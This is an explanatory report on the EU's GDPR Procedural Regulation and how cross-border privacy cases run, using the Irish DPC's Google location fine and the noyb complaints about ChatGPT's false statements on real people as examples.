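# The GDPR Procedural Regulation and cross-border cases against AI companies

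## How cross-border GDPR cases are decided, and how the reform came about

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data (any information about an identifiable person). It has applied since 25 May 2018, and it also covers companies outside the EU that target or monitor people in Europe. A company that trains a language model on personal data, or runs a chatbot that produces it, must follow the same rules as a bank or a social network. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, the GDPR Procedural Regulation, sets out how national regulators must work together, and how fast, when a case crosses borders, without changing the rules that companies must follow. It applies from 2 April 2027.

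Each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) has a supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR. The authority can investigate after a complaint or open an inquiry on its own initiative, and it can restrict or ban a company's processing of data. For serious violations, it can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mildebrath (2024), in *Newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement in cross-border cases*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. The heads of the national authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (the Board, or EDPB), which settles disputes between the authorities.

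### One company, one lead authority

Before the GDPR, a multinational could face parallel proceedings in several countries, because every authority applied its own state's data protection law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, one national authority now leads all of a company's cross-border cases, and the others have a say in the result. *Explaining one-stop-shop* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a European Commission draft of January 2012, which presented it as a simplification for business. To balance the lead authority's power, negotiators later added the other authorities' right to object and arbitration by the Board.

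The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, and it is the company's only point of contact. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides why and how the company processes personal data, and has the power to enforce those decisions, that office counts instead. Any other authority is an "authority concerned" if the company has an establishment on its territory, if the processing substantially affects people there, or if it received the complaint. Under these rules, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has led the largest cases against Meta, Google, LinkedIn and TikTok, and has become the most important privacy regulator in Europe for large technology companies.

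A company with no establishment in the EU, such as a young AI firm with users across Europe but no office there, has no lead authority, even if it appoints a legal representative in the Union. Every national authority can investigate it and act against it separately. The one-stop-shop spares a company with a Dublin office from this. The Board's annual report, EDPB (2026), describes a taskforce for cases without a lead authority. It began with ChatGPT, and in 2025 the Board extended its mandate to generative AI. Authorities use the taskforce to exchange information on their investigations and coordinate public statements, but each still makes its own decisions.

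### A case from complaint to final decision

Until April 2027, cross-border cases follow the original procedure, most of which is in Article 60 of the GDPR. A person complains to a data protection authority, usually the one in their own country. That authority passes the complaint to the lead authority, which investigates. During the investigation, the lead authority and the authorities concerned must share all "relevant information" with each other. Once the lead authority has reached a conclusion, it writes a draft decision, which already has the form and content of the final one, and sends it to the authorities concerned.

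The authorities concerned then have four weeks to raise a relevant and reasoned objection. If none objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft, and the others have two weeks to object to the new version. If it rejects one, it must refer the dispute to the Board, which rules only on the points raised in the objections. The Board has one month, extendable by a second, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision in line with the Board's binding decision.

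Rijo gives an example of each course. The French group La Quadrature du Net complained about LinkedIn to the DPC, which circulated a draft decision in July 2024. Nobody objected, and the DPC fined the company €310 million on 24 October. The DPC's draft on WhatsApp, from December 2020, drew objections from eight authorities. The Board ruled on 28 July 2021, and the fine of €225 million followed on 20 August. Getting from the draft to the fine took about three months without a dispute and about eight with one. Nearly all of the GDPR's time limits apply to this stage. It sets none for the investigation before the draft, which can take as long as the lead authority's national law allows.

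Under the urgency procedure in Article 66, an authority concerned can act without waiting for the lead authority if it sees an urgent need to protect people. It can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it wants permanent measures, it can then ask the Board for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Facebook Belgium* (2021) that an authority other than the lead may go to court itself in specific circumstances, including under this procedure.

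### Why cases stalled

The Commission described the problem in the memorandum to its 2023 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)348* (2023). Article 60 only outlines how authorities cooperate, leaving hearings, access to the file and most deadlines to national laws, which differ a great deal. One authority might accept a complaint that another would reject for lack of information. Some authorities gave complainants the same rights as the company under investigation, while others hardly involved them. Only some issued a formal decision whenever they dropped a complaint. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that files many cross-border complaints, some member states do not even have a codified administrative procedure.

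These differences slow cases down. Under Article 60, the company is presumed to have been heard before the lead authority circulates a draft decision. If national law schedules the hearing at another point or gives the company fewer documents, the final decision is easier to challenge in court. The Commission also found that authorities cooperated too little before the draft decision, so disagreements over key issues that they could have discussed at the start came up only after the investigation was over. The Board had to settle eight such disputes between the 2020 review of the GDPR and the 2023 proposal.

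Not all of the delay is procedural. Mildebrath's list of flaws includes authorities that lack the resources to cooperate properly and lead authorities that may use their position to hold up cases, either to defend their own legal views or to shield businesses. The European Parliament named the Irish and Luxembourg authorities in a 2021 resolution, and two months later it called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Ireland. The Irish DPC rejected the criticism, saying that it ran by far the most large cross-border investigations and that by the end of April 2023 it had concluded 75% of the cross-border complaints for which it was the lead authority. Its critics, noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, responded by pointing to the record €1.2 billion fine on Meta, which took ten years of proceedings and an estimated €10 million in costs.

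Both sides' figures can be correct, because a closure rate counts a quickly settled request for a copy of one's data and a decade of litigation against Meta as one complaint each. Advocate General Michal Bobek, an adviser to the Court of Justice, called the fear of under-enforcement "hypothetical and unsubstantiated", but added that the system would need major revision if that fear came true. Procedural rules can solve only part of the problem. As Mildebrath notes, the Commission's proposal did not change authorities' funding, and the reformed system would still depend on their resources and willingness to act.

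### The Board's figures for 2025

Statistics on cross-border cases are still limited after eight years of the GDPR. In 2025, authorities entered 414 new cross-border cases in the Board's register and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, including 572 final decisions. Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* gives 350 new cases for 2024, so the number rose by about 18%.

Final decisions outnumber new cases, which suggests that many of the decisions closed cases from earlier years. However, the Board's tally does not show how long the cases took or separate small complaints from large investigations.

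The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted no binding decisions in 2025, which it interpreted as progress in building consensus. That may be right, but the disputes these decisions resolve can arise only once there is a draft decision, so the count of disputes doesn't include investigations that never get that far.

PPC Land's *EU's attempt to fix GDPR enforcement backfires spectacularly* gives the closest available figure for how long cases take. Authorities report an average of around eight months per case, and about four and a half months in member states that already have deadlines. Routine complaints most likely dominate this average, so it is a poor guide to how long a case against a large AI provider will take. The new regulation will help a little, because Article 34 of the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of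 Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), requires the Board to publish the average duration of concluded cases every year. That figure will still leave out open cases.

### From the Commission's proposal to the final law

The push for common rules came partly from the regulators. In October 2022 the Board sent the Commission a "wish list" of procedural points that EU law could harmonise. On 4 July 2023 the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a regulation that aimed for smoother cooperation, faster remedies for individuals and the same procedural rights for companies whichever authority leads the case. The proposal relied mainly on early agreement. The lead authority would send the others a summary of key issues near the start, so that they could argue about the scope of the case then rather than at the end. In return, the proposal narrowed the objections they could raise later against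 the draft decision. Mildebrath thought this trade left the authorities concerned worse off, since a lead authority could disregard more of their concerns without the dispute going to the Board.

The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on 19 September 2023. According to CR-online's *Additional Procedural Enforcement Rules for GDPR*, they welcomed the proposal and its use of the wish list, and urged its timely adoption. Agence Europe's *Harmonisation of GDPR rules* (2023) adds that they wanted clearer dispute resolution and harmonised conditions for admitting complaints. The Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, was more critical. It said the proposal set no convincing duties or deadlines for lead authorities, although many people saw them as the bottleneck, yet gave the authorities concerned extra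 work and fewer chances to intervene.

Deadlines became the main disagreement between the institutions. The Commission had argued against setting a deadline for every stage, because investigations vary so much in complexity and authorities have discretion in how they run them. The time limits it proposed mostly concerned disputes before the Board.

On 10 April 2024, the European Parliament adopted its position by 329 votes to 213, with 79 abstentions. It wanted a time limit on the whole investigation. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs agree their position on strengthening the enforcement of data protection rules*, the lead authority would have to deliver a draft decision within nine months of receiving a complaint, unless the situation was exceptional. Parliament also asked for a joint case file open to the parties, a right to go to court when an authority missed its deadlines,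 and a power for the Board to settle procedural disagreements during an investigation.

The Council, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its position on 13 June 2024. Mildebrath (2024), in *Newly proposed GDPR procedural rules*, judged that it went largely in Parliament's direction while staying closer to the Commission's text. But the Council and Parliament were far apart on time limits. The Council had set limits for individual steps, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency note* (2025), a working paper from the negotiations in March 2025, added them up to 18 months. The lead authority could then extend this once, for a period of its own choosing. Parliament's negotiators said a fixed maximum was non-negotiable. The Presidency, which negotiated for the governments, suggested 18 months plus at most 18 more, provided that the lead authority, not the Board, controlled the extension.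 That total of 36 months was longer than the 33 that noyb, as PPC Land reported, warned some governments' proposals would allow.

On 16 June 2025, Parliament and the Council agreed on deadlines of 15 months for a normal case, extendable when it is complex, and 12 months for a simple one. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, the early exchange on scope and the rules on hearings come from the Commission's proposal. The Council added an early resolution procedure for complaints and a simpler form of cooperation for easy cases, and Parliament added an electronic file that the authorities share. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, acknowledged that the deadlines were a benefit but told Euronews (2025) that citizens would end up with "less rights and less enforcement".

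Parliament then approved the text on 21 October 2025, by 533 votes to 43 with 68 abstentions, and the Council followed on 17 November. According to *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026), the regulation was adopted on 26 November, was published in the Official Journal on 12 December, entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027.

Only part of the regulation will cover cases already under way when it begins to apply. The new chapters on cooperation and access to files cover only complaints lodged, and own-initiative inquiries opened, after that date. The chapters on disputes before the Board and on its urgent opinions and decisions cover any case referred to the Board from then on, however old. A complaint lodged against an AI company in March 2027 will therefore be investigated under the old cooperation rules, and the new rules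 will apply to it only if it ends up before the Board.

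## Deadlines and disputes between regulators, with the Google case of 2018 to 2026 as the example

### The Google location case

On 27 November 2018, seven consumer organisations complained to their national authorities about Google's tracking of people's location. All seven are members of BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, and their complaints relied on research by BEUC's Norwegian member. According to BEUC's *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints* (2020), Google collected location data through two settings, Location History and Web & App Activity, and used manipulative design to get people to keep them on. Such data can reveal that someone went to a protest march or a cancer clinic.

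The DPC became lead authority for the complaints only in July 2019. On 4 February 2020 it opened an own-initiative inquiry into the matters they raised. The consumer groups were parties to the complaints but not, in principle, to the inquiry, even though the DPC said the inquiry's outcome would inform its decision on the complaints. In BEUC's press release that day, *Google in cross hairs of Irish data protection authority for location tracking* (2020), its director general, Monique Goyens, said any further delay would be "unacceptable".

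The inquiry took more than six and a half years. On 21 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced fines totalling €403 million and gave Google six months to make its processing comply with the GDPR. It found that Google had processed location data from the two settings unlawfully and unfairly, and had kept it for too long. It also found that Google had not been transparent about both settings and a third feature, Location Accuracy, which helps Android phones determine their location. The announcement does not mention a decision on the 2018 complaints.

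The DPC examined Google's conduct only up to the day the inquiry opened, so its findings covered conduct that was more than six years old when it published them. Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated" (Fortune, *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations*, 2026). An AI provider that replaces its models every few months could give the same answer much sooner.

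The DPC thanked the other authorities for their cooperation and mentioned no dispute before the Board. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before the draft decision, at the stage where the GDPR sets no time limit.

### Fines that Ireland has not collected

Google has not had to pay yet. Under Irish law, a fine from the DPC becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it, and an appeal blocks collection until the court has ruled. The company then has 28 days from confirmation to pay. The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reported on 9 November that Google had challenged the decision in court. The decision contains eight findings of infringement and eight fines.

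The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The DPC's *Fines*, a table last updated in April 2026, lists the individual amounts. A March 2022 fine on Meta accounts for €17 million of the money collected. Every larger fine was under appeal, including WhatsApp's from 2021.

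The new regulation does not change this stage. Its deadlines end with the authority's final decision, so a faster investigation would make the appeal start sooner but not shorten it.

### The new deadlines for an investigation

In the final text, the European Parliament and Council set a deadline for almost every step between a complaint and a draft decision. The authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to send it to the presumed lead authority. That authority then has six weeks to confirm that it is competent. If the authorities disagree about who should lead, the Board decides. If the presumed lead authority does nothing, the authority that received the complaint must refer the question to the Board. For the Google complaints, those twelve weeks would have ended on 19 February 2019, about five months before the DPC took over.

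The main deadlines run from the date the lead authority confirms its competence. Within three months, it must send the authorities concerned a summary of key issues, with the main facts, the legal questions and the parts of the GDPR it plans to investigate. Where it can, it also names the measures it might impose. The authorities concerned have four weeks to comment, and the lead authority then has four weeks to reply and explain how it will take the comments into account. It can extend each period by two weeks.

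An authority that still disagrees has a month to formally request assistance or a joint investigation. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The GDPR gives the Board two weeks to decide, and the main deadline stops running in the meantime.

The scope of an investigation matters a great deal in AI cases. After a complaint about one false answer from a chatbot, an authority could investigate only that answer or all the personal data the company used to train the model. The second investigation would take far more work and could have far larger consequences for the company.

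If the lead authority intends to find an infringement, it must next write preliminary findings. The other authorities have four to six weeks to comment on them, and the company then has three to six weeks to respond. The draft decision is due 15 months after the lead authority confirms its competence.

The exchanges use up much of that time. If the summary arrives at the end of month three, comments and replies last until about month five or six. The consultation on the preliminary findings takes another seven to twelve weeks at the end. That leaves roughly six to eight months in between to investigate with a settled scope. The lead authority can also gather evidence during the exchanges, but it may not yet know which questions it needs evidence to answer.

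In exceptional cases, the lead authority can extend the 15-month deadline once, by up to 12 months, if a case is complex. It must give the other authorities at least four weeks' notice with its reasons, and they have two weeks to object. The lead authority must take their objections into account but makes the decision itself. Large AI investigations will nearly always be complex enough to justify an extension, so 27 months is a more realistic deadline for them. If the lead authority misses the extended deadline, other authorities can more easily take temporary measures in their own countries.

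These deadlines might not have covered the Google inquiry in full. Both the three-month and the 15-month periods run from the confirmation of competence, which follows the receipt of a complaint. The regulation also applies to own-initiative inquiries but sets no equivalent starting point for them. The Google case involved complaints, and a complainant keeps that status even if the authority deals with the complaint through its own inquiry. The DPC would therefore probably have had to issue a draft decision on the complaints within the time limit. It is unclear whether the inquiry itself would have had to meet the same limit, and an inquiry not prompted by a complaint seems to have no deadline.

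### The simple procedure

The lead authority can use a simple cooperation procedure for easier cases, and must then submit its draft decision within 12 months. A case qualifies if there is no reasonable doubt about its scope and if the legal and factual questions don't need the full exchange between authorities, for example because earlier decisions have answered them. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the lead authority then doesn't have to submit a summary of key issues. It also skips the formal preliminary findings, although the company must still have a chance to be heard.

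The lead authority has to announce its choice within six weeks of confirming its competence. Any authority concerned can block the choice by objecting within two weeks.

Few cases against large AI providers will qualify for the simple procedure. According to recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the procedure should not in principle apply to cases that affect large numbers of people in several member states, raise a general legal question, involve systemic problems or concern an overlap between data protection law and other fields. A complaint about how a widely used model handles personal data could meet all of these descriptions. Such cases are excluded because authorities in many countries have a stake in them and would have little say before the draft under the simple procedure. Recitals only guide how people read the articles, so a lead authority could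 still try the simple procedure if nobody objected.

### When the authorities still disagree

The authorities concerned will still have four weeks to object once the lead authority shares its draft decision. Article 23 will require an objection to rest on facts and legal points in the draft or in the file that the authorities share. An objection cannot normally reopen the scope of the investigation if the authorities agreed on it, if the Board settled it, or if nobody commented on the summary of key issues. An authority can then raise scope again only if the lead authority failed to investigate what it had agreed to or what the Board had ordered, or if new information shows that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights.

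An authority that does not comment on the summary therefore loses most of its chance to argue for a wider investigation later. This matters in AI cases because the summary may arrive before anyone outside the company knows much about the training data. The authority can still use the exception for new information, but it has to show a significant risk, not merely that the investigation missed something.

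In December 2022, after objections about the scope of the DPC's investigations into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the Board told the DPC to investigate further and prepare new draft decisions. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order this. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC. The Board keeps this power under the new rules, but authorities will mostly have to bring disputes over scope to it near the start of an investigation.

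Under the Procedural Regulation, the lead authority has three months after the objection period ends to submit a revised draft or refer the dispute to the Board. The GDPR itself sets no limit for this step. The Board then has up to four weeks to check whether the objections are admissible, and its existing time limits start only after that check. If the Board intends to rely on new facts or legal arguments, it must let the company respond in writing, which can add two weeks.

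Since February 2026, companies have also been able to challenge the Board's binding decisions directly in the EU courts. WhatsApp tried this after the Board's 2021 decision, but the General Court rejected the action as inadmissible, reasoning that only the DPC's final decision affected WhatsApp directly. In *WhatsApp v EDPB* (C-97/23 P), the Court of Justice disagreed because the DPC had no discretion over the points the Board had settled, and sent the case back to the General Court. A company can now challenge the Board's decision in Luxembourg and the DPC's in Dublin at the same time, which will probably further delay payment of the largest fines.

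### From complaint to decision

Without a dispute or an extension, the time limits add up to just under 20 months: twelve weeks to transfer the complaint and confirm the lead authority, 15 months for the draft, four weeks for objections and one month to adopt the final decision. A dispute adds nearly seven months if every step takes as long as the rules allow. The table applies these limits to the complaints against Google.

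| Course of the case | Time from complaint to final decision | Latest date for the Google complaints |
|---|---|---|
| No dispute, no extension | About 20 months | July 2020 |
| Dispute, no extension | About 27 months | February 2021 |
| No dispute, full extension | About 32 months | July 2021 |
| Dispute and full extension | About 39 months | February 2022 |
| Actual decision in the inquiry | About 94 months | September 2026 |

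Even the slowest of these routes would have ended more than four years before the DPC fined Google. But the totals leave out any pause while the Board rules on scope, and they assume that the lead authority refers the dispute without first revising its draft. Each revision gives the other authorities two more weeks to object and the lead authority up to three more months to respond. The regulation does not limit the number of revisions.

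The new rules will hardly speed up disputes between regulators. They allow almost nine months from draft to final decision when a case goes to the Board, and the WhatsApp case took about eight months under the old rules. The new time limit on investigations is what would have shortened the Google case.

### What happens when an authority is late

Under Article 14, a step that an authority takes after its deadline remains valid, and so does the final decision. This makes sense, because otherwise a company could escape a fine by pointing to the regulator's delay, and might have a reason to cause delays. But the rule also weakens the deadline, because an authority can miss it without putting its case at risk.

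Article 15 sets a limited consequence for missed deadlines. The GDPR already lets people go to court if an authority does not handle their complaint. From April 2027, the judges in such a case must consider whether the authority missed the deadline for a draft, a revised draft or a final decision, including any extension. A missed deadline will be evidence for the complainant, but it won't win the case automatically. The article does not cover a late summary of key issues, so an authority can fall behind in the first months without giving a complainant anything to use under it.

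Parliament had wanted a right to go to court over missed deadlines, but the negotiations left only the duty on judges. Complainants must also sue where the authority has its seat, so someone in Austria has to challenge a delay by the DPC in Ireland, which noyb warned would be practically impossible for most people. An own-initiative inquiry has no complainant who could sue over a delay.

### Whether the new rules will be faster

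noyb published its criticism while the negotiations were still going on, and called the drafts "Complex & Unstable". It counted roughly ten types of procedure, each with variants, and objected that authorities would write key documents before they had properly heard the parties. It expected more mistakes, and so more appeals. Max Schrems said the 33-month limit then under discussion would be a "free pass" for authorities to delay. The adopted limits are not far below that: a lead authority that uses the full extension can take about 30 months from the complaint to its draft decision.

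The legislators counted on early agreement to save that time later. Under the recitals, formal objections should become a last resort.

The Google case supports neither side fully. Early consensus mainly prevents disputes after the draft decision, and there is no sign that such a dispute delayed this case. But noyb's prediction of slower procedures is hard to apply to an investigation that took more than twice as long as the slowest route in the table. If the DPC keeps to the new deadlines, large cases will be much faster than this one, even with the extra paperwork.

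noyb's argument is stronger for small complaints. Next to the current average of about eight months, a limit of 12 or 15 months asks little of authorities and could become the normal duration. The recitals do mention that a complaint may take less time than the limit allows, but no rule obliges an authority to finish an easy case sooner.

The DPC had three other inquiries into Google under way in September 2026. The investigation deadlines do not apply to cases that are already open, so the DPC can still take as long over these inquiries as Irish law allows. Articles 14 and 15 are in the same chapter as the deadlines, so they will not apply to older complaints either.

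For a complaint against an AI company lodged on 3 April 2027, the draft decision would be due by late September 2028 under the ordinary procedure, or a year later with the full extension. If the case then went to the Board, the final decision could come as late as June 2030.

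## Complainants' rights, with the complaints about ChatGPT as the example

### How the ChatGPT case moved from Rome to Dublin

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without an establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The Garante was also concerned about the legal basis for the processing, the lack of information for users and the lack of age checks. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make changes. The Board set up its ChatGPT taskforce the same month.

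The Garante continued its investigation and sent OpenAI formal allegations on 26 January 2024. OpenAI had by then incorporated an Irish subsidiary, four days after the data breach. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became the company's lead authority. Other authorities with open investigations then handed their files to the DPC, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante kept its case and, in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It also found that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT on users' personal data, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

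A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company gains a main establishment before the final decision. The Garante replied that the one-stop-shop covered only continuing infringements, and that these had ended before OpenAI set up in Ireland. The judge rejected this because a court would then have to examine the merits of a case to find out which authority could investigate it.

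The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully, which is now a question for the DPC. The Procedural Regulation does not change the rule that defeated the Italian fine. A company under investigation in several countries can still bring all the cases before one authority by moving its main establishment to that authority's country before a final decision.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had no EU establishment when its chatbot became popular in January 2025, so the Garante could order it to stop processing Italian users' data without waiting for a lead authority. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Decisions against such companies can be hard to enforce. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), four authorities have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of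 roughly €100 million, and the company ignores the fines.

### The complaints about false statements

noyb has filed two complaints about false statements that ChatGPT produced about real people. In the first, lodged in Austria in April 2024, a public figure wanted OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong date of birth. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the data. It could only block it on certain prompts, which according to noyb leaves the false information in the system.

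The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It produced a story in which he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it gave the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop it producing inaccurate results.

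The Norwegian authority forwarded the complaint to the DPC, where it was still pending when noyb published its annual report in 2026. noyb has not reported a decision on the Austrian complaint either. The new rules on hearings and file access will not apply to these cases because both predate April 2027, but the cases show what the rules would mean for someone in Holmen's position.

### Getting a complaint accepted

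Under Article 4 of the final text from the European Parliament and Council, a cross-border complaint needs only the complainant's name and contact details, information that helps identify the company, and a description of the alleged infringement. An organisation such as noyb must also prove that it is properly constituted and that the complainant has authorised it to act. No authority may ask for more before accepting the complaint, although national formalities such as language, signature and time limits still apply. Holmen, for example, would have to describe the false story but would not have to explain why ChatGPT had produced it.

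If something is missing, the authority has two weeks to declare the complaint inadmissible and give its reasons. If the authority finds the complaint complete, the lead authority must accept that finding. The DPC could therefore no longer turn away a complaint that the Norwegian authority had accepted, which removes one of the old obstacles.

The complaint must concern the complainant's own data. Someone who sees a chatbot inventing crimes about a neighbour can report it, but does not become a complainant. Complainants don't have to contact the company first unless they are relying on a right that starts with a request, such as the right to have data corrected. The public figure in the Austrian case would therefore have to write to OpenAI before complaining. Holmen's complaint relied on the accuracy principle, which applies whether or not anyone has made a request.

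Complainants need to deal only with the authority that received their complaint, which communicates with the lead authority for them. Every complaint must also end in a decision that they can challenge in court. This guarantee matters even to people who expect their complaint to be rejected, because complaints have got lost in some cases, as noyb described in its critique of the negotiations.

The regulation could also help complainants when an authority replaces a complaint with its own inquiry. In September 2025, noyb complained in Lithuania about Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company that sells "reputation reports" on people, including some AI-generated content. The Lithuanian authority opened its own investigation and stopped examining the complaint, because national law does not allow both at once. It promised to tell noyb the outcome, which noyb could appeal. Under the new rules, the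 complainant could still comment on the preliminary findings that relate to the complaint.

People can also complain to an authority and sue the company at the same time, as someone defamed by a chatbot may well want to do. The EU's highest court decided in June 2026 that an authority may not reject a complaint solely because a court case against the company is pending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling* (2026).

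### Early resolution and the chatbot that invents facts

Article 5 lets an authority close some complaints without a full investigation. The complaint must concern a person's rights under Chapter III of the GDPR, such as access to data, correction or erasure. The authority that received the complaint can use this procedure before passing the case on, and the lead authority can use it until it sends its preliminary findings to the other authorities.

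The authority needs evidence that the infringement has ended. It then tells the complainant in plain language that it considers the complaint to have lost its purpose, and explains what closing the case would mean. The complainant has four weeks to object. An objection stops the early resolution, and the text does not require the complainant to give reasons. If the complainant does not reply, the authority can close the case.

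Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a woman was convicted of fraud. She asks the company to correct or erase the claim, gets no result and complains. The company then installs a filter that stops the chatbot from answering questions about her, and shows the authority test prompts that no longer produce the claim.

The company could argue that the infringement has ended. A language model usually generates a false story when a user asks, rather than storing it as a sentence that someone could edit, so if the claim no longer appears, there may be no inaccurate statement left to correct. The Board wants authorities to assess separately, case by case, whether the model itself still contains personal data about her.

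But a filter does not correct anything, and it may also block accurate answers about her. A differently worded prompt might get past it, and the company might not apply it to its next model. If she asked for erasure and the model does contain her data, the filter does not remove that data. A few successful tests therefore shouldn't be enough to close the complaint. The authority would need tests with many different prompts, an explanation of what remains in the model and some assurance about later versions. Article 5 requires "supporting evidence" but does not specify how strong it must be.

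Much therefore depends on whether she objects. She can test the chatbot herself, but the authority's notice does not have to include the company's technical evidence, so she may find it hard to judge whether the filter will last. According to the recitals, early resolution should apply only where the complainant can properly assess the proposed outcome. A careful authority would have to explain the filter to her before relying on her failure to object.

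Under Article 23, the other authorities cannot formally object to a draft decision that closes a case through early resolution, so they cannot make up for a complainant's missed objection. The lead authority can still investigate the wider problem afterwards, but it does not have to. A company could therefore install a filter for each person who complains while its model continues to generate false statements about other people.

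The wording of a complaint may determine whether early resolution is available. The Austrian complaint concerned a request to correct or erase data, which falls under Chapter III of the GDPR. Holmen's complaint cited the accuracy principle, which is in Chapter II, and an authority would have trouble using early resolution for a complaint based on that principle alone. The Procedural Regulation's transitional rule does not mention early resolution, so it is unclear whether the DPC could use the procedure from April 2027 for complaints already pending.

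### Hearings and access to the file

If the lead authority wants to reject all or part of a complaint, it must first send its reasons to the authority that received it. That authority passes them on to the complainant, who has between three and six weeks to reply in writing. If the reply doesn't change the lead authority's position and no other authority objects, the authority that received the complaint adopts the decision to reject it. The complainant can then challenge the decision in that country's courts, which is an advantage over having to sue the DPC in Ireland.

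If the lead authority intends to find an infringement, the complainant receives a non-confidential version of the preliminary findings and can comment on the parts that relate to the complaint. The company has broader rights at this stage and later.

| Step | Complainant | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings | Non-confidential version | All allegations, the evidence relied on and the factors for any fine |
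| Reply | Three to six weeks, in writing | Three to six weeks, in writing or at an oral hearing |
| Access to the lead authority's file | On request, if the decision could harm the complainant's interests | Access together with the preliminary findings |
| New points in a revised draft | A hearing if the draft rejects all or part of the complaint | A hearing if the draft finds an infringement |
| Dispute before the Board | A hearing if the ruling could lead to full or partial rejection | A hearing on new facts or legal arguments |

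The lead authority may base its draft decision only on allegations and facts that the company has had a chance to answer, but complainants have no matching guarantee. The company can also challenge the Board's binding decision directly in the EU courts, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) confirmed in the WhatsApp case.

The difference in file access matters most when the lead authority agrees with the complainant but orders too little. For example, the DPC might find that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle in a case like Holmen's, but order only a filter and no change to the model. It is unclear from the regulation's text whether this would count as rejecting part of his complaint. If it does, he can ask for the file and respond before the draft decision. If the complaint is instead treated as successful, he may have no right under the regulation to see the evidence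 that persuaded the DPC that a filter was enough. National law can give him wider access, but only the lead authority's national law applies, which in OpenAI's case is Irish law.

Neither side can see the correspondence between the authorities or their shared electronic file. Trade secrets and other confidential information are also withheld, and AI companies are likely to claim this protection for details of their training data and filters. The company must give reasons for each claim and, where possible, provide a version that the authority can disclose. The authority then decides on the claim and may remove only what is necessary to protect the confidential information.

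### Do the rules favour companies?

EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) warned that the agreed text could turn people into "passive observers in their own cases". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that includes noyb, objected that authorities could withhold documents, change the scope of a complaint or settle it early, potentially without hearing the person affected. It had wanted a joint case file open to everyone involved. It did welcome the new deadlines and the duty to issue a decision in every case.

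noyb had objected to late hearings on similar grounds: companies know best how their systems work, and complainants know best what went wrong. noyb later acknowledged that Parliament and the Council had added some basic rights for complainants. The Commission's proposal would have largely removed them from the procedure.

In the recitals, the legislators describe an investigation as part of an authority's public duties and say that the company and the complainant "are not in the same procedural situation". The company must be able to answer every allegation because it may face a heavy fine. The complainant faces no penalty, and has procedural rights only as far as the case affects their own rights and freedoms.

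That explains why the company should have an oral hearing or learn how the authority plans to calculate a fine. It is a weaker reason for keeping evidence from the person whose data is at issue. Holmen can help the DPC check whether a filter works by reporting what ChatGPT still produces when someone types his name, and he can do that better if he knows what OpenAI has told the DPC.

EDRi's worry about early settlements is less convincing now that any complainant can stop one by objecting, although people who miss the letter or don't understand it could still lose their chance to object. Its concern about scope is stronger, because the authorities decide the scope in the summary of key issues, and complainants have no right to comment on that summary. They may learn only from the preliminary findings that a complaint about a model's training has become an investigation of one false answer.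 But the company has no right to comment on the summary either, so this part of the procedure supports noyb's complaint about late hearings more than the claim that the rules favour companies.

### The Ballmann ruling

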